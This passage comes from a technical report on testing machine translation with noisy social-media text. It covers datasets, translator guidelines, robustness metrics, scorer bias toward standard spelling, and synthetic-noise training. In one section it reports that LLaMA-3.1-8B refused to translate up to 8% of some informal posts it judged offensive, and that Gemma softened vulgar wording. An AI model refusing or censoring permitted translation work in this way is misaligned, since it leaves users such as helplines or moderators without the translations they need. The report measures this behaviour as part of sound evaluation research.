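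Clean versions can also change the practical conclusion drawn from a whole test set. On the noisy English–German sentences, ONLINE-W scored 80.9 COMET and another online system, ONLINE-B, scored 81.5. On the clean versions, ONLINE-W scored 89.2 and ONLINE-B scored 86.7. The noisy scores give little reason to prefer either system, but ONLINE-W is the better choice for someone who can correct the input before translation.

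The weak point of a triple is that the person who writes the clean version may misunderstand the post. The reference will then probably be wrong too, and a system that translates the post correctly will lose points. The value of d also reflects every change the normaliser made. In RoCS-MT these changes usually include punctuation or capitals, so a loss on a sentence with a misspelling may not come from the misspelling. Correcting one item at a time, as Rosales Núñez and colleagues did, separates these effects but takes much more work.

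### Other sets

*FooTweets* contains English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup with German translations. It was designed with sentiment analysis in mind, and the translations were meant to keep the tone of the tweets. For example, one reference translates "niceeee" as "schööön". The dataset is useful for testing whether enthusiasm or sarcasm survives translation, though the tweets cover a narrow range of topics.

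*MMTC*, the Multilingual Microblog Translation Corpus (2022), also consists of Twitter posts. Many posts in its French–English part start with a list of usernames, which can distort the scores badly. Nishimwe and colleagues found that NLLB-200 mostly copied the usernames, while language models tended to leave them out and scored up to about 10 COMET points lower. When they prompted one of these language models, Gemma-2-9B, to keep such items, its score rose by up to 9 points. A tester who doesn't care about usernames should remove them from the sources, references and outputs before scoring.

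*PFSMB* (2019) adds English translations to the French Social Media Bank, which was built by searching for particular non-standard words. According to Bawden and Sagot, this gives noisier text than MTNT's method but makes the set depend more on the words chosen for the search. One sentence is "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila je te rendrez heureus", in which "stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"). Gemma-2-9B began its translation "Thomas stopped". *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level* (2021) reports that both PFSMB and MTNT have a strikingly high share of words missing from the training data, even compared with a news test set from a different domain. PFSMB is the better choice for testing how a system handles very irregular French.

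*MultiLexNorm* (2021) has noisy sentences in several languages and a normalised form for each word, but no translations. Peters and Martins seem to have been the first to use it for machine translation, and they scored the outputs by quality estimation, which needs no reference translations. This makes the dataset useful for source languages that have no translated test set. Its corrections apply to words, so it is less useful for studying errors such as a missing word or a confused sentence structure.

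*C-MTNT* (2023) pairs MTNT's noisy sources with translations cleaned up by GPT-4. The references are more uniform as a result, but they may favour systems that write like GPT-4, and there are still no clean sources. *PheMT* (2020) organises user-generated sentences by linguistic phenomenon, which helps developers who already suspect a particular weakness.

| Set | Noisy text | Translations | Clean source | Good for |
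|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTNT | Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese | English to and from French and Japanese | No | French or Japanese forum text, fine-tuning, older comparisons |
| RoCS-MT | English Reddit posts | French, German, Czech, Ukrainian, Russian | Yes | Separating the effect of noise from other difficulties |
| FooTweets | English football tweets | German | No | Tone and sentiment |
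| MMTC | Tweets in several languages | French–English and others | No | Usernames, hashtags and links |
| PFSMB | French social media posts | English | No | Very irregular French |
| MultiLexNorm | Text in several languages | None | Yes, word by word | Languages without a translated set |

### How selection distorts a test set

Developers cannot use any of these sets to estimate how often noise occurs in their own users' messages. MTNT and RoCS-MT were built by searching for noisy text. If one message in ten is as noisy as RoCS-MT and the rest are clean, a loss of 8 points on RoCS-MT means an average loss of only 0.8 points over all messages. To estimate the average loss for a more typical mixture, a developer needs to measure how often noise occurs in a random sample of real messages.

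Filters also miss some errors. MTNT's second step keeps only comments containing a word that is absent from millions of clean sentences. A comment whose only error is "could of" for "could have" does not pass, because both words are common, while a correctly spelt comment about an obscure musician can. Filters of this kind therefore select text with unfamiliar names and topics as well as noisy text.

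Selecting texts with a list of search terms can also make the spellings in a test set more repetitive. Words with missing vowels take few different forms in RoCS-MT, as the previous section noted. Some of that repetition probably comes from the search, because Bawden and Sagot's search terms included "ppl", "pls", "plz" and "tmrw". A random sample of messages might well contain a wider variety.

Another shortcut is to run candidate sentences through a translation model and keep the ones it gets wrong. This takes little effort and produces a hard test, but one that is unfair to that model. Suppose systems A and B each mistranslate 20% of all sentences, and B fails on half of the sentences that A gets wrong. On a test set made from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, entirely because of how the sentences were selected.

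Inconsistent capitals hurt Rosales Núñez and colleagues' recurrent model much more than their Transformer, so a test set chosen from the recurrent model's failures would probably contain far too many sentences with inconsistent capitals for testing the Transformer. Choosing sentences without looking at any system's output avoids this problem. If that yields too few difficult sentences, a builder can use failures from several unrelated systems and leave those systems out of the comparison.

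### Offensive content and missing instructions

Bawden and Sagot kept ordinary swearing in RoCS-MT but removed posts that were sexual, insulting or about sensitive subjects such as suicide and drug addiction. This is understandable for a public dataset that people have to annotate and translate, but it hides refusals to translate such posts. Nishimwe and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model, refused to translate some texts that it treated as offensive or harmful. With a plain prompt, it refused 3% of PFSMB requests. With detailed translation instructions, which included keeping profanity, it refused up to 8% on PFSMB and MMTC but no more than 4% on RoCS-MT and FooTweets. They suggest that the filtering of RoCS-MT may explain its lower rate.

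RoCS-MT lacks the messages most likely to make a system refuse to translate. For a crisis helpline or a moderation team, a refusal may be worse than a clumsy translation, so they would need to add a private set of sensitive messages, translated by people who have agreed to work on them.

It can also be unclear how the translators were meant to handle noise. Nishimwe and colleagues left MTNT out of their comparison of translation guidelines because its makers gave no details of any. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019), by contrast, mentions an instruction to keep all the noise-related properties of the source. In one of the sample pairs that Michel and Neubig put on MTNT's web page, "tho" and "til" become standard French, while in another, a string of Japanese laughter ("wwwwww") becomes "hahahaha". If the translators had such an instruction, they didn't follow it consistently.

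This affects scoring because a system may lose points for keeping a feature in one sentence and for removing it in the next. Anyone who commissions translations should therefore write down the instructions and publish or store them with the data.

### Public test data and private alternatives

The web text used to train language models may include the test sets. Bawden and Sagot warned that GPT-4 had quite possibly been trained on the source sentences of RoCS-MT, since they came from public Reddit posts. They added that future models might also train on the reference translations, even though the release labels them as test data. MTNT has been available to download since 2018 and RoCS-MT since 2023, so this concern applies to practically every current model.

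A triple does not protect against this. A model trained on the noisy sentence and its translation may translate that sentence well without handling similar noise any better. The measured loss d would then shrink, and the model would look more robust than it is. A model trained on only the Reddit post probably gains a smaller advantage, but it may still have learned an unusual spelling from the post used to test it.

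The best remedy is a private set of messages written after the model's training data ends. It doesn't have to be large. For n independent sentences whose losses have a standard deviation of σ, the margin of error on the average loss is roughly 2σ/√n. With σ = 15 COMET points and 400 sentences, the margin is ±1.5 points, which is small enough to detect a loss of 5 points but too large to rank two systems whose losses differ by half a point.

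Sentences by the same writer are not independent, because someone who leaves out vowels in one sentence will often do it in the next. RoCS-MT has about five sentences per post, so its 1,922 sentences carry less information than the same number from different people. A new set should take one or two sentences from each of many writers and store the surrounding text separately for the translators to consult. With an existing set, a tester can calculate the margin of error by resampling whole posts instead of single sentences. MTNT's files include a comment number that makes this possible.

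A sensible private set would have two parts. The first is a random sample of real messages, which shows how common each kind of noise is and how much translation quality users lose on average. Most of those messages may be nearly clean, so the second part should contain messages that people chose for their difficulty. The two parts should have separate scores. Both need clean versions of their messages, ideally with a second person checking the doubtful ones.

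This should take less time per sentence than Rosales Núñez and colleagues needed, because a developer who only wants to know the total loss doesn't have to label each departure from the standard. The messages should also stay off public websites, and testers should send them only to translation services that agree not to train on them. Otherwise, the next model may have seen this set too.

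## Deciding what a correct translation is, and measuring what noise costs

To measure how much noise lowers quality, a tester first has to decide what a good translation of a noisy sentence is. In one French tweet in MMTC, the writer complains of a headache and "un réveil casse couille". The human translator rendered this wake-up as "a pain in the ass", while the language model Gemma-2-9B produced "a rough awakening", which gives the same facts without the vulgarity. Someone collecting reports of headaches could use either version, but someone studying how angry people are would consider the model's version wrong.

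### What four datasets asked of their translators

Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions behind four of the test sets described in the previous section: RoCS-MT, FooTweets, MMTC and PFSMB. For each of their twelve kinds of non-standard language, they recorded what the human translators were supposed to do. The instructions contain three different actions:

- *Normalise*: write the standard form, so that "TBH" becomes the equivalent of "to be honest".
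- *Copy*: leave the item exactly as it is, which is usual for links and emojis.
- *Transfer*: use a similar non-standard form in the other language, so that "LOL" becomes the French "MDR".

They added two actions that translation models perform even though no dataset requires them. *Omit* means leaving something out, such as a username. *Censor* means replacing an offensive word with a milder one, as Gemma did with the wake-up.

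All four datasets agree on five of the twelve kinds. Translators should correct grammar and spelling, copy emojis, copy links and usernames, and translate open swearing as swearing. They disagree about the other seven:

| In the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthened words | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Unusual capitals | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
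| Unusual punctuation | Normalise | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Abbreviations such as "gonna" | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |
| Acronyms such as "TBH" | Normalise, if natural | Normalise, if natural | Transfer | Transfer |
| Hashtags | Copy | Copy | Transfer | Transfer if part of the grammar, otherwise copy |
| Masked swear words | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |

RoCS-MT and PFSMB are the furthest apart. PFSMB's translators turned "ouiii" into "yesss", whereas RoCS-MT's rules would require a plain "yes". BLEU treats "yes" and "yesss" as two unrelated words, so a system can lose points on one dataset for an output that would have been correct on the other. (Normalising doesn't always make a text more polite. For a masked swear word, it means writing the word out in full.)

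Some entries in the table describe what translators did rather than the instructions they were given. PFSMB's written instructions are only two sentences long, and those for FooTweets don't cover every case, so Nishimwe and colleagues filled the gaps by looking at the translations.

### Giving the same instructions to a model

If the datasets define a good translation differently, a model might score better when the prompt states which definition applies. Nishimwe and colleagues tested this with three open language models, Gemma-2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Tower-7B. Each model translated the datasets with a plain prompt and with a prompt containing twelve instructions, one for each kind of non-standard language. The instructions were sometimes those for the dataset being translated and sometimes those for a different one. The team scored the outputs with COMET, BLEU and COMETKiwi, and treated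 COMET differences of up to half a point as negligible.

Only Gemma responded to the instructions in an informative way. On RoCS-MT, the matching instructions raised its COMET score by just 0.21 points, and the instructions from each of the other datasets lowered it. PFSMB's instructions, which preserve the most non-standard language, lowered it most. On FooTweets, MMTC and PFSMB, instructions from any of these three datasets helped, and the best score on FooTweets came from PFSMB's instructions rather than its own.

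This is probably because Gemma writes fairly standard language by default, which suits RoCS-MT but lowers its scores on the other three datasets. However, RoCS-MT's instructions also raised the scores on those three, though usually by less, so the gains can't all come from matching the references' informality. On MMTC, most of the gain came from keeping usernames, which every set of instructions requires.

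Instructions don't always work, as the other two models show. Tower's scores rose by at most 0.6 COMET points, and its wording hardly changed. LLaMA's scores mostly fell, by up to 6 points on FooTweets. The refusals described earlier explain only part of the FooTweets drop, because a 4% refusal rate would lower the average by at most 4 points even if every refused request scored zero. The main findings about matching instructions therefore rest on one model with 9 billion parameters, and current models may well follow such instructions better.

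Gemma didn't follow the instructions reliably either. It translated "#WorldCup" as "#Weltmeisterschaft" after an instruction to copy hashtags, and sometimes added swear words that weren't in the source. Some of the instructions also conflict. Correcting spelling and preserving lengthened words require different treatments of "niceeee", and in some cases Gemma responded by repeating a letter indefinitely. In another sentence, it translated the French abbreviation "mtn" ("now") as "rn now", which means "right now now", and the sentence's COMET score fell from 85.5 to 79.8.

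Instructions about style also don't teach a model to read an unfamiliar spelling. PFSMB's instructions raised the COMET score of the "stoplé" ("please") sentence from 63.0 to 68.3, but Gemma still translated the word as "stopped". An English reader of either version wouldn't know that the writer was pleading with Thomas, but a tester who looked only at the score would record a five-point improvement.

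Instructions sometimes restore content that the model otherwise leaves out. For "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn", Gemma's default French translation had no word for "literally". With RoCS-MT's instructions, the translation included "littéralement", and the score rose from 82.5 to 97.4. Reading some of the outputs therefore helps in interpreting a higher score.

### The case for a clean translation

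Bolding, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data*, instead expect a good system to turn a noisy source sentence into a clean translation. By this standard MTNT is a flawed test, because its reference translations contain noise too. In one pair, the French begins "REEEEEEEEE les normies" and the English reference begins "REEEEEE bored of the normies", so a system that produced a tidy English sentence would lose points.

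They used GPT-3.5 to write new references for the same noisy sources and called the result C-MTNT. (Nishimwe and colleagues name GPT-4 as the model that did the cleaning, but Bolding and colleagues used GPT-4 only to judge the results.) They made three versions:

1. In the *bilingual* version, GPT-3.5 received the noisy source and the old reference, and cleaned the reference.
2. In the *monolingual* version, it received only the old reference.
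3. In the *translation* version, it received only the noisy source and translated it into clean language.

Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasons. One reduced "Je suis tellement heureuxxxx!!" and an emoji to "Je suis tellement heureux!" A separate program compared the new sentence with the original for meaning. If the similarity was below 0.7 on a scale where 1 is identical, GPT-3.5 had to try again, up to ten times.

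The cleaning worked well in French. In the bilingual version, spelling and grammatical errors fell from 7.1 to 0.6 per 100 tokens, slang from 2.2 to 0.7 and profanities from 5.5 to 0.5. English errors fell from 1.7 to 0.7 per 100 tokens. The Japanese references barely changed, and detected slang rose slightly.

Four members of the team also compared the versions of 100 French–English references without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the bilingual version, followed by the translation version, and GPT-4 ranked them in the same order. When GPT-3.5 wasn't given the source, it tended to add information or remove something important.

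Bolding and colleagues then tried to show that C-MTNT is a better test of robustness. They trained translation models on noisy source sentences, made by adding noise, paired with clean target sentences, and compared them with a model trained without the noise. For French to English, one kind of training noise raised BLEU from 23.1 to 25.0 on the original MTNT, a relative gain of 8.5%, and from 25.3 to 28.3 on the bilingual version of C-MTNT, a relative gain of 12%. They take the larger gain as a sign that C-MTNT is the better test.

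The larger gain shows that this kind of training, whose target sentences were all clean, raises scores more against the cleaned references. It doesn't settle which references are right, and it can't show that users want clean translations. The translation version has another weakness, because if GPT-3.5 misreads the noisy source, its mistake is treated as the correct translation.

Which view is better depends on who reads the translation. Clean output is best for a support team reading translated customer messages. The staff need to know which product broke and what the customer wants, and preserving "plz" or a missing capital only slows them down. Clean output is also best for translations stored in a search index or a database, where a non-standard spelling may prevent a match.

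Preserving the style is better for content moderation, research on opinions and chats between friends. A moderator has to judge how aggressive a message is, and can't do that well if cleaning removes nine tenths of the profanity, as it did in the French references. Someone reading a friend's message probably wants to know whether it was a joke.

RoCS-MT's rules mix the two by correcting the spelling but keeping the swearing, which would suit a support team that wants to notice angry customers. If style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using several references with different degrees of formality, or a scorer that needs no reference. If it does matter, they suggest giving the same written instructions to the translation model and to a language model that grades the output. This seems sensible, although they didn't test such a grader.

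### Measuring the loss with reference translations

Once the target is fixed, a tester can calculate the loss d from the previous section, which is the score from the clean source minus the score from the noisy one. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, use a ratio instead:

robustness = s(T(x′), y) / s(T(x), y)

As before, x is the clean source and x′ the noisy one. A value of 1 means that the noise did no measurable damage.

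In their hypothetical example, one model falls from 40 to 38 BLEU on noisy text and another stays at 37. The ratios are 0.95 and 1, so the second model is more robust. But the first still translates the noisy text better, so it is the better choice for text of this kind. The ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a defence against noise works. In one of their experiments, two English–German models both scored about 39.7 BLEU on clean news. After a program misspelt about 10% of the words, one scored 29.4 and the other 33.1, giving ratios of 0.74 and 0.84.

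For neural scores, differences are easier to interpret than ratios, because a very bad translation can still get a COMET score well above zero. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) adapts the measure to use differences in BLEURT, another neural score, and applies it to both natural grammatical errors and synthetic misspellings. It subtracts the clean score from the noisy one, so a loss is negative.

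A single difference describes the damage at one level of noise. To summarise their results for levels from 10% to 100%, Peters and Martins defined *COMET-slope*. If C(p) is the COMET score, calculated with the clean source, when a share p of the words has been altered, they fit a straight line to the change in the score:

C(p) − C(0) ≈ b × p

The slope b, called the COMET-slope, is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means a more robust system. The line must pass through the origin because unaltered text causes no loss.

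For English–French translation with swapped letters, the slopes were −71.02 for the small OPUS-MT model and −4.46 for GPT-3.5. If 20% of the words are altered, p is 0.2, and the line predicts the following:

| | OPUS-MT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| COMET on clean text | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| COMET-slope | −71.02 | −4.46 |
| Predicted change at 20% | −14.2 | −0.9 |
| Predicted score at 20% | 73.5 | 87.9 |

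The two systems are about one point apart on clean text, but the predicted gap on the noisy text is more than 14 points, a difference that the clean scores don't show.

The slope is less reliable for the small amounts of noise that occur in most real messages. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line through zero is a weighted average of (C(p) − C(0))/p, with weights proportional to p². If the tests run in steps of ten percentage points, the results at 80%, 90% and 100% together have 64% of the weight, while those at 10% and 20% have just over 1%. This doesn't matter if the score falls in a straight line, but if most of the damage happens at low noise levels and the curve then flattens, the slope will underestimate the loss at 10% or 20%. A tester whose users misspell 2% of their words should measure the loss near that level directly.

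A slope also applies to only one kind of noise. When the program doubled letters instead of swapping them, the slope for the same OPUS-MT model was −47.42.

### Measuring the loss without reference translations

Many collections of noisy text, such as marked essays by language learners, include corrections but no reference translations. A tester can still compare the system's output from the noisy source, y′, with its output from the corrected source, ŷ.

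*Faux-BLEU* does this by using ŷ as the reference, which gives BLEU(y′, ŷ). Anastasopoulos (2019) introduced it in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, assuming that a good system's translation of the corrected sentence is close to correct. The scores aren't comparable with normal BLEU scores, because two outputs of one system tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a human translation. *Faux-COMET* does the same with COMET instead of BLEU.

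Anastasopoulos also used a stricter measure, the percentage of sentences whose two outputs are identical. This is easy to understand, but it counts a harmless synonym as a failure.

None of these measures takes account of how different the two source sentences were. A missing comma should change the translation less than five misspelt words. Anastasopoulos therefore proposed a noise ratio:

noise ratio = (100 − BLEU(y′, ŷ)) / (100 − BLEU(x′, x))

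Suppose the two source sentences have a BLEU overlap of 80 and the two outputs have an overlap of 60. The ratio is (100 − 60) / (100 − 80) = 2, so the outputs differ twice as much as the sources. Anastasopoulos interprets any value above 1 as a sign that the system has amplified the noise. That may be a little harsh, because correcting one English word can legitimately change the endings of several German ones.

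Niu and colleagues measure *consistency* in a similar way. BLEU gives a different result depending on which sentence serves as the reference, so they calculate it in both directions and take the harmonic mean:

consistency = 2ab / (a + b), where a = BLEU(y′, ŷ) and b = BLEU(ŷ, y′)

In one of their examples, a model translated a Finnish sentence as "It certainly seems very likely." After one letter changed in the word for "seems", the translation became "It will probably darken quite probably." The two outputs share very few words, so consistency is low, and the second is also obviously a worse translation. But a system could also translate the noisy version with different words that are equally good, which would make consistency low without any loss of quality.

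Across the models and noise levels that Niu and colleagues tested, the correlation between consistency and their robustness ratio was between 0.91 and 0.98 within each language pair. They conclude that consistency can substitute for robustness as a measure when there are no reference translations. They tested only one type of model and two kinds of synthetic noise, misspellings and changed capitals, so the relationship could be weaker for language models that paraphrase more freely.

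Consistency can also be a goal in itself. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) examines small changes to the source that don't change the correct translation, and scores quality and consistency separately. If another program uses the translations, for example to sort complaints by topic, it could put two equally good translations of the same complaint in different categories.

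Peters and Martins wanted a measure that allows for good paraphrases, so they used quality estimation:

ΔQE = QE(x, ŷ) − QE(x, y′)

QE is a COMETKiwi score. Both terms use the clean source x, even though the system produced y′ from the noisy one, so COMETKiwi scores y′ against what the writer meant and never has to process the noisy text. A value near zero means the noise did little damage, and a large positive value means it did a lot.

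The measures can rank systems differently. On German–English social media text, NLLB-200 had a slightly higher faux-BLEU than the language model TowerInstruct (75.8 against 74.6), but TowerInstruct had a better faux-COMET (89.9 against 87.5) and a smaller ΔQE (2.2 against 2.7). Peters and Martins infer that NLLB keeps more of the same words, while TowerInstruct preserves more of the meaning. Meaning matters more to most users, so faux-BLEU shouldn't be the only measure.

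### Failures that these measures miss

All measures that compare a system's output on clean and noisy input miss errors that appear in both outputs. Suppose a system leaves out the negation in "I can't recommend this seller" and produces the same translation with or without typos. Consistency and faux-BLEU are then perfect, the robustness ratio is 1 and the loss is zero, although the translation means the opposite of what the customer wrote. A tester should always check the quality of the output on noisy input as well as the change from clean input.

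Averages can also hide serious failures. If 2% of messages lose 50 points each and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 1 point.

Peters and Martins found a less extreme version of this when they ran a neural spelling corrector on English MTNT comments before translating them into French. With TowerInstruct, the average COMET score fell by only 1.3 points, but 29.2% of the sentences got a better translation and 34.5% got a worse one.

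Besides the average, a tester can easily report the percentage of sentences that lose more than, say, 20 points, and read the fifty with the largest losses. Breaking the results down by kind of noise also helps, as Rosales Núñez and colleagues did with their French sentences. Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, redesigned the labels in their dataset partly to allow such a breakdown.

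Detecting rare failures takes a larger sample than estimating an average. If one message in a thousand is badly mistranslated, a random test of 400 messages has a 67% chance of containing no such message. Finding no failures in 400 messages is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%. Where such failures could do serious harm, it makes sense to search for them deliberately, for example among messages in which a misspelling changes a number, a name or a negation.

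An improvement on synthetic noise may also fail to carry over to natural noise. Niu and colleagues trained some of their models with BPE-dropout, which varies how words are split so that unusual pieces of words become more familiar. For French to English, this raised the robustness ratio on synthetic misspellings from 83% to 89%. On the real comments in MTNT, the models with and without BPE-dropout both scored 45.84 BLEU. The team suggests that the ordinary training data may already have contained the most common natural misspellings.

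### Scorers that prefer standard spelling

Scorers are applied to the translation itself, so non-standard spelling in the output can distort the score. This is a minor problem when the output should use standard spelling, but a serious one when the translator is supposed to preserve informal spelling or the target language has no standard spelling.

Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, tested this for Swiss German, which people spell roughly as they speak it. Ten systems per dialect translated English news into the dialects of Bern and Zurich, and native speakers rated the results. The researchers then took pairs of translations that had both received a perfect rating but had different spellings. For each pair they wrote a third sentence with a changed meaning. One set looks like this:

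| | Swiss German | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde. | Six members of staff have been treated for injuries. |
| B | Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde. | The same as A |
| C | Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde. | Six members of staff were punished because of injuries. |

If A were the reference, C would share six of its seven words and B only four. A measure of word overlap would therefore score C, in which the staff were punished, higher than B.

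A scorer passes the test if the difference between A and B is smaller than the drop from the worse of the two to C:

|s(A) − s(B)| < min(s(A), s(B)) − s(C)

BLEU passed in 14% of cases for Bern and 19% for Zurich. The 2022 version of COMET passed in 24% and 31%, and COMETKiwi in 24% and 29%. Aepli and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is right for a scorer that always puts C last and otherwise guesses. Three scores drawn at random from the same range would pass only one time in six, so COMET does somewhat better than pure guessing, though it still fails most of the time.

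COMET was much better at comparing whole systems than at judging individual sentences. For each dialect, the systems' average COMET scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the human ratings. Agreement on individual sentences, calculated with a different measure, was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. A developer could reasonably use COMET to choose between two very different Swiss German systems, but not to decide which individual translations need correcting.

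The poor results have several plausible causes. The language model inside COMET had not been trained on Swiss German text, and COMET's training on human ratings often included standard German. Aepli and colleagues expected this to favour standard German spellings, though their test doesn't isolate that cause. They partly remedied the problem by training the underlying language model on about 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web before training it to score translations. Agreement with the human ratings of individual sentences rose from about 0.19 to 0.30, and the pass rate on the test above reached 32% for Bern and 35% for Zurich. Adding random typos to the scorer's training data also helped, but less.

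Similar problems occur in other languages. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) mentions an experiment on translating standard Korean into the Jeju dialect, where a program that merely copied its input got a high BLEU score. *LQM* (2026), which concerns errors in the translation of Arabic dialects, leaves out COMET because COMET's scores may be less reliable for varieties that are rare in its training data.

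Nowshin, Porag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection*, report a case in which BLEU seems to favour output that ignores the requested dialect. Their system, which translates into a chosen Arabic dialect, scored 8.2 BLEU. The baseline, NLLB-200, scored 13.8, although it tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic whatever the requested dialect. When GPT-5 rated how well the outputs matched the dialect, the new system got 4.8 out of 5 and NLLB-200 got 1.0.

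This is weak evidence of bias in BLEU. The references were mostly in standard Arabic, so a dialect translation was bound to lose points. GPT-5 was also told to ignore whether the meaning was right, and no native speakers checked the outputs. The new system might have written better dialect and still translated less accurately.

The same ambiguity affects informal translations into French or English. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave Gemma the instructions from PFSMB, COMETKiwi scored Gemma's outputs lowest on every dataset except MMTC. They attribute this to COMETKiwi's difficulty with non-standard text, but the instructions also produced real mistakes such as "rn now", so some of the lower scores may have been accurate.

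A tester can check a scorer for this bias with a small version of the Swiss German test. The tester takes a few dozen translations that a native speaker considers perfect and makes two copies of each, one with a different but acceptable informal spelling and one with a single word changed so that the meaning is wrong. If the scorer often gives a higher score to the copy with the wrong meaning, people will have to judge the informal translations instead.

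## Training on synthetic noise, and whether it helps with natural noise

Developers can try to reduce the harm noise does to translation quality by training the system on noisy source sentences paired with correct translations. Real examples are scarce, so developers usually add synthetic noise to clean parallel data. The first large experiment suggested that a system trained this way learns to handle synthetic errors but not natural ones. Later experiments had better results with natural typos, but not with slang.

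### How noise injection works

The developer first chooses some operations. These are five common ones, applied to words from the sentence "The driver left the parcel behind the gate":

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete a letter | parcel → pacel |
| Insert a random letter | behind → behkind |
| Substitute a random letter | driver → drimer |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | gate → gaet |
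| Substitute a neighbouring key | left → lefr |

The operations used to add synthetic noise should reflect how errors get into the text. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025), which deals with damaged ancient texts, replaces some letters with a "missing character" symbol and others with letters that look similar, but neither operation would make much sense for phone messages.

The developer also has to choose a noise rate and decide how much of the text to leave clean. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, left each word alone with a probability of 60% and applied deletion, insertion, substitution or swapping with a probability of 10% each. For an English–French system, their recipe might turn the example into this training pair:

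- Source: The drimer left the pacel behkind the gate.
- Translation: Le livreur a laissé le colis derrière le portail.

The French side stays the same. Their program draws new errors each time the model goes through the training data, so on the next pass the source might be "The driver lfet the parcel behind hte gate". In the notation used earlier, training minimises the average of

−log p(y | x′), where x′ is drawn from q(x′ | x)

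The model therefore has to make the same translation y probable for many versions of x, including some in which "parcel" is intact.

If each word has a 60% chance of staying clean, an eight-word sentence has no noise only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). Other methods keep more clean text. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, left half of their documents untouched and drew a separate noise rate for each of the others. Náplava and colleagues trained the model on both the original sentences and the noisy ones.

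### The first results

Belinkov and Bisk tested three models on translating TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English. The char2char model reads and writes single characters, and Nematus uses subword units. The charCNN model builds a representation of each word from its letters with a convolutional network, which detects short letter patterns. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves and used existing versions of the other two.

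There were four kinds of synthetic noise. Besides the letter swaps and keyboard slips described at the start of the report, they scrambled whole words, either completely or with the first and last letters fixed. They applied these operations to every word that was long enough. For natural errors they used the recorded misspellings described earlier, with German ones from Wikipedia edits and learners' texts. The table gives BLEU scores for models trained only on clean text:

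| Language and model | Clean | Swaps | Keyboard slips | Fully scrambled | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

The Czech scores fell in much the same way. Reading single letters did not prevent the drop, although one might expect a model that does so to cope better with a wrong letter than one that reads larger units.

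They then retrained charCNN on noisy text. For mixtures, the program picked one kind of noise at random for each sentence. These are the French results:

| Noise in the training data | Clean test | Keyboard slips | Fully scrambled | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 17.42 |
| Scrambling | 39.53 | 3.11 | 39.73 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.49 | 38.88 | 1.08 | 16.86 |
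| Scrambling and keyboard slips | 39.23 | 38.22 | 39.13 | 18.71 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 1.03 | 36.00 |
| Natural errors and keyboard slips | 38.47 | 38.62 | 1.52 | 34.66 |
| All three | 36.97 | 35.25 | 36.64 | 31.77 |

The model became very good at translating the kinds of noise it had trained on. After training on scrambled words, it translated completely scrambled French almost as well as the original model translated clean French. But training on a mixture of scrambled words and keyboard slips raised the score on natural errors by only 1.3 points. The same mixture added 1.6 points in German and lowered the score from 10.20 to 8.72 in Czech.

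Belinkov and Bisk emphasise the mixture of all three kinds of noise, which had the best average over all the tests. That average includes tests on completely scrambled words, which people rarely type. Training on natural errors and keyboard slips worked better on both clean text and human errors, so it suits someone who cares only about those.

To find out why synthetic noise helped so little, they examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About a third (34%) followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"). Another 32% had letters missing, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" ("to experience"). The rest included wrong verb forms, extra letters and a few swaps. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but none of the four synthetic operations imitates pronunciation or removes a letter.

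Another reason may be that training on scrambled words taught the model to disregard letter order. After this training, its letter-pattern detectors gave nearly equal weight to every position. This helps with scrambled words, but most of the German errors changed which letters a word contained. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that ignores letter order by averaging the letters of each word. It scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 12.58 on natural errors.

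Correcting the errors before translation wasn't enough either. The researchers ran the natural errors through Google's spelling checker, accepted the first suggestion each time and gave the result to Google Translate. In French, the errors had lowered BLEU from 43.3 to 16.7, and the checker raised it to 21.4. In German, the checker raised BLEU from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. In Czech, BLEU fell from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms and the first one was wrong.

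### What the natural-error test measured

The score of 36.00 after training on natural errors is doubtful evidence that only real errors prepare a model for real errors, because of how the errors got into the text.

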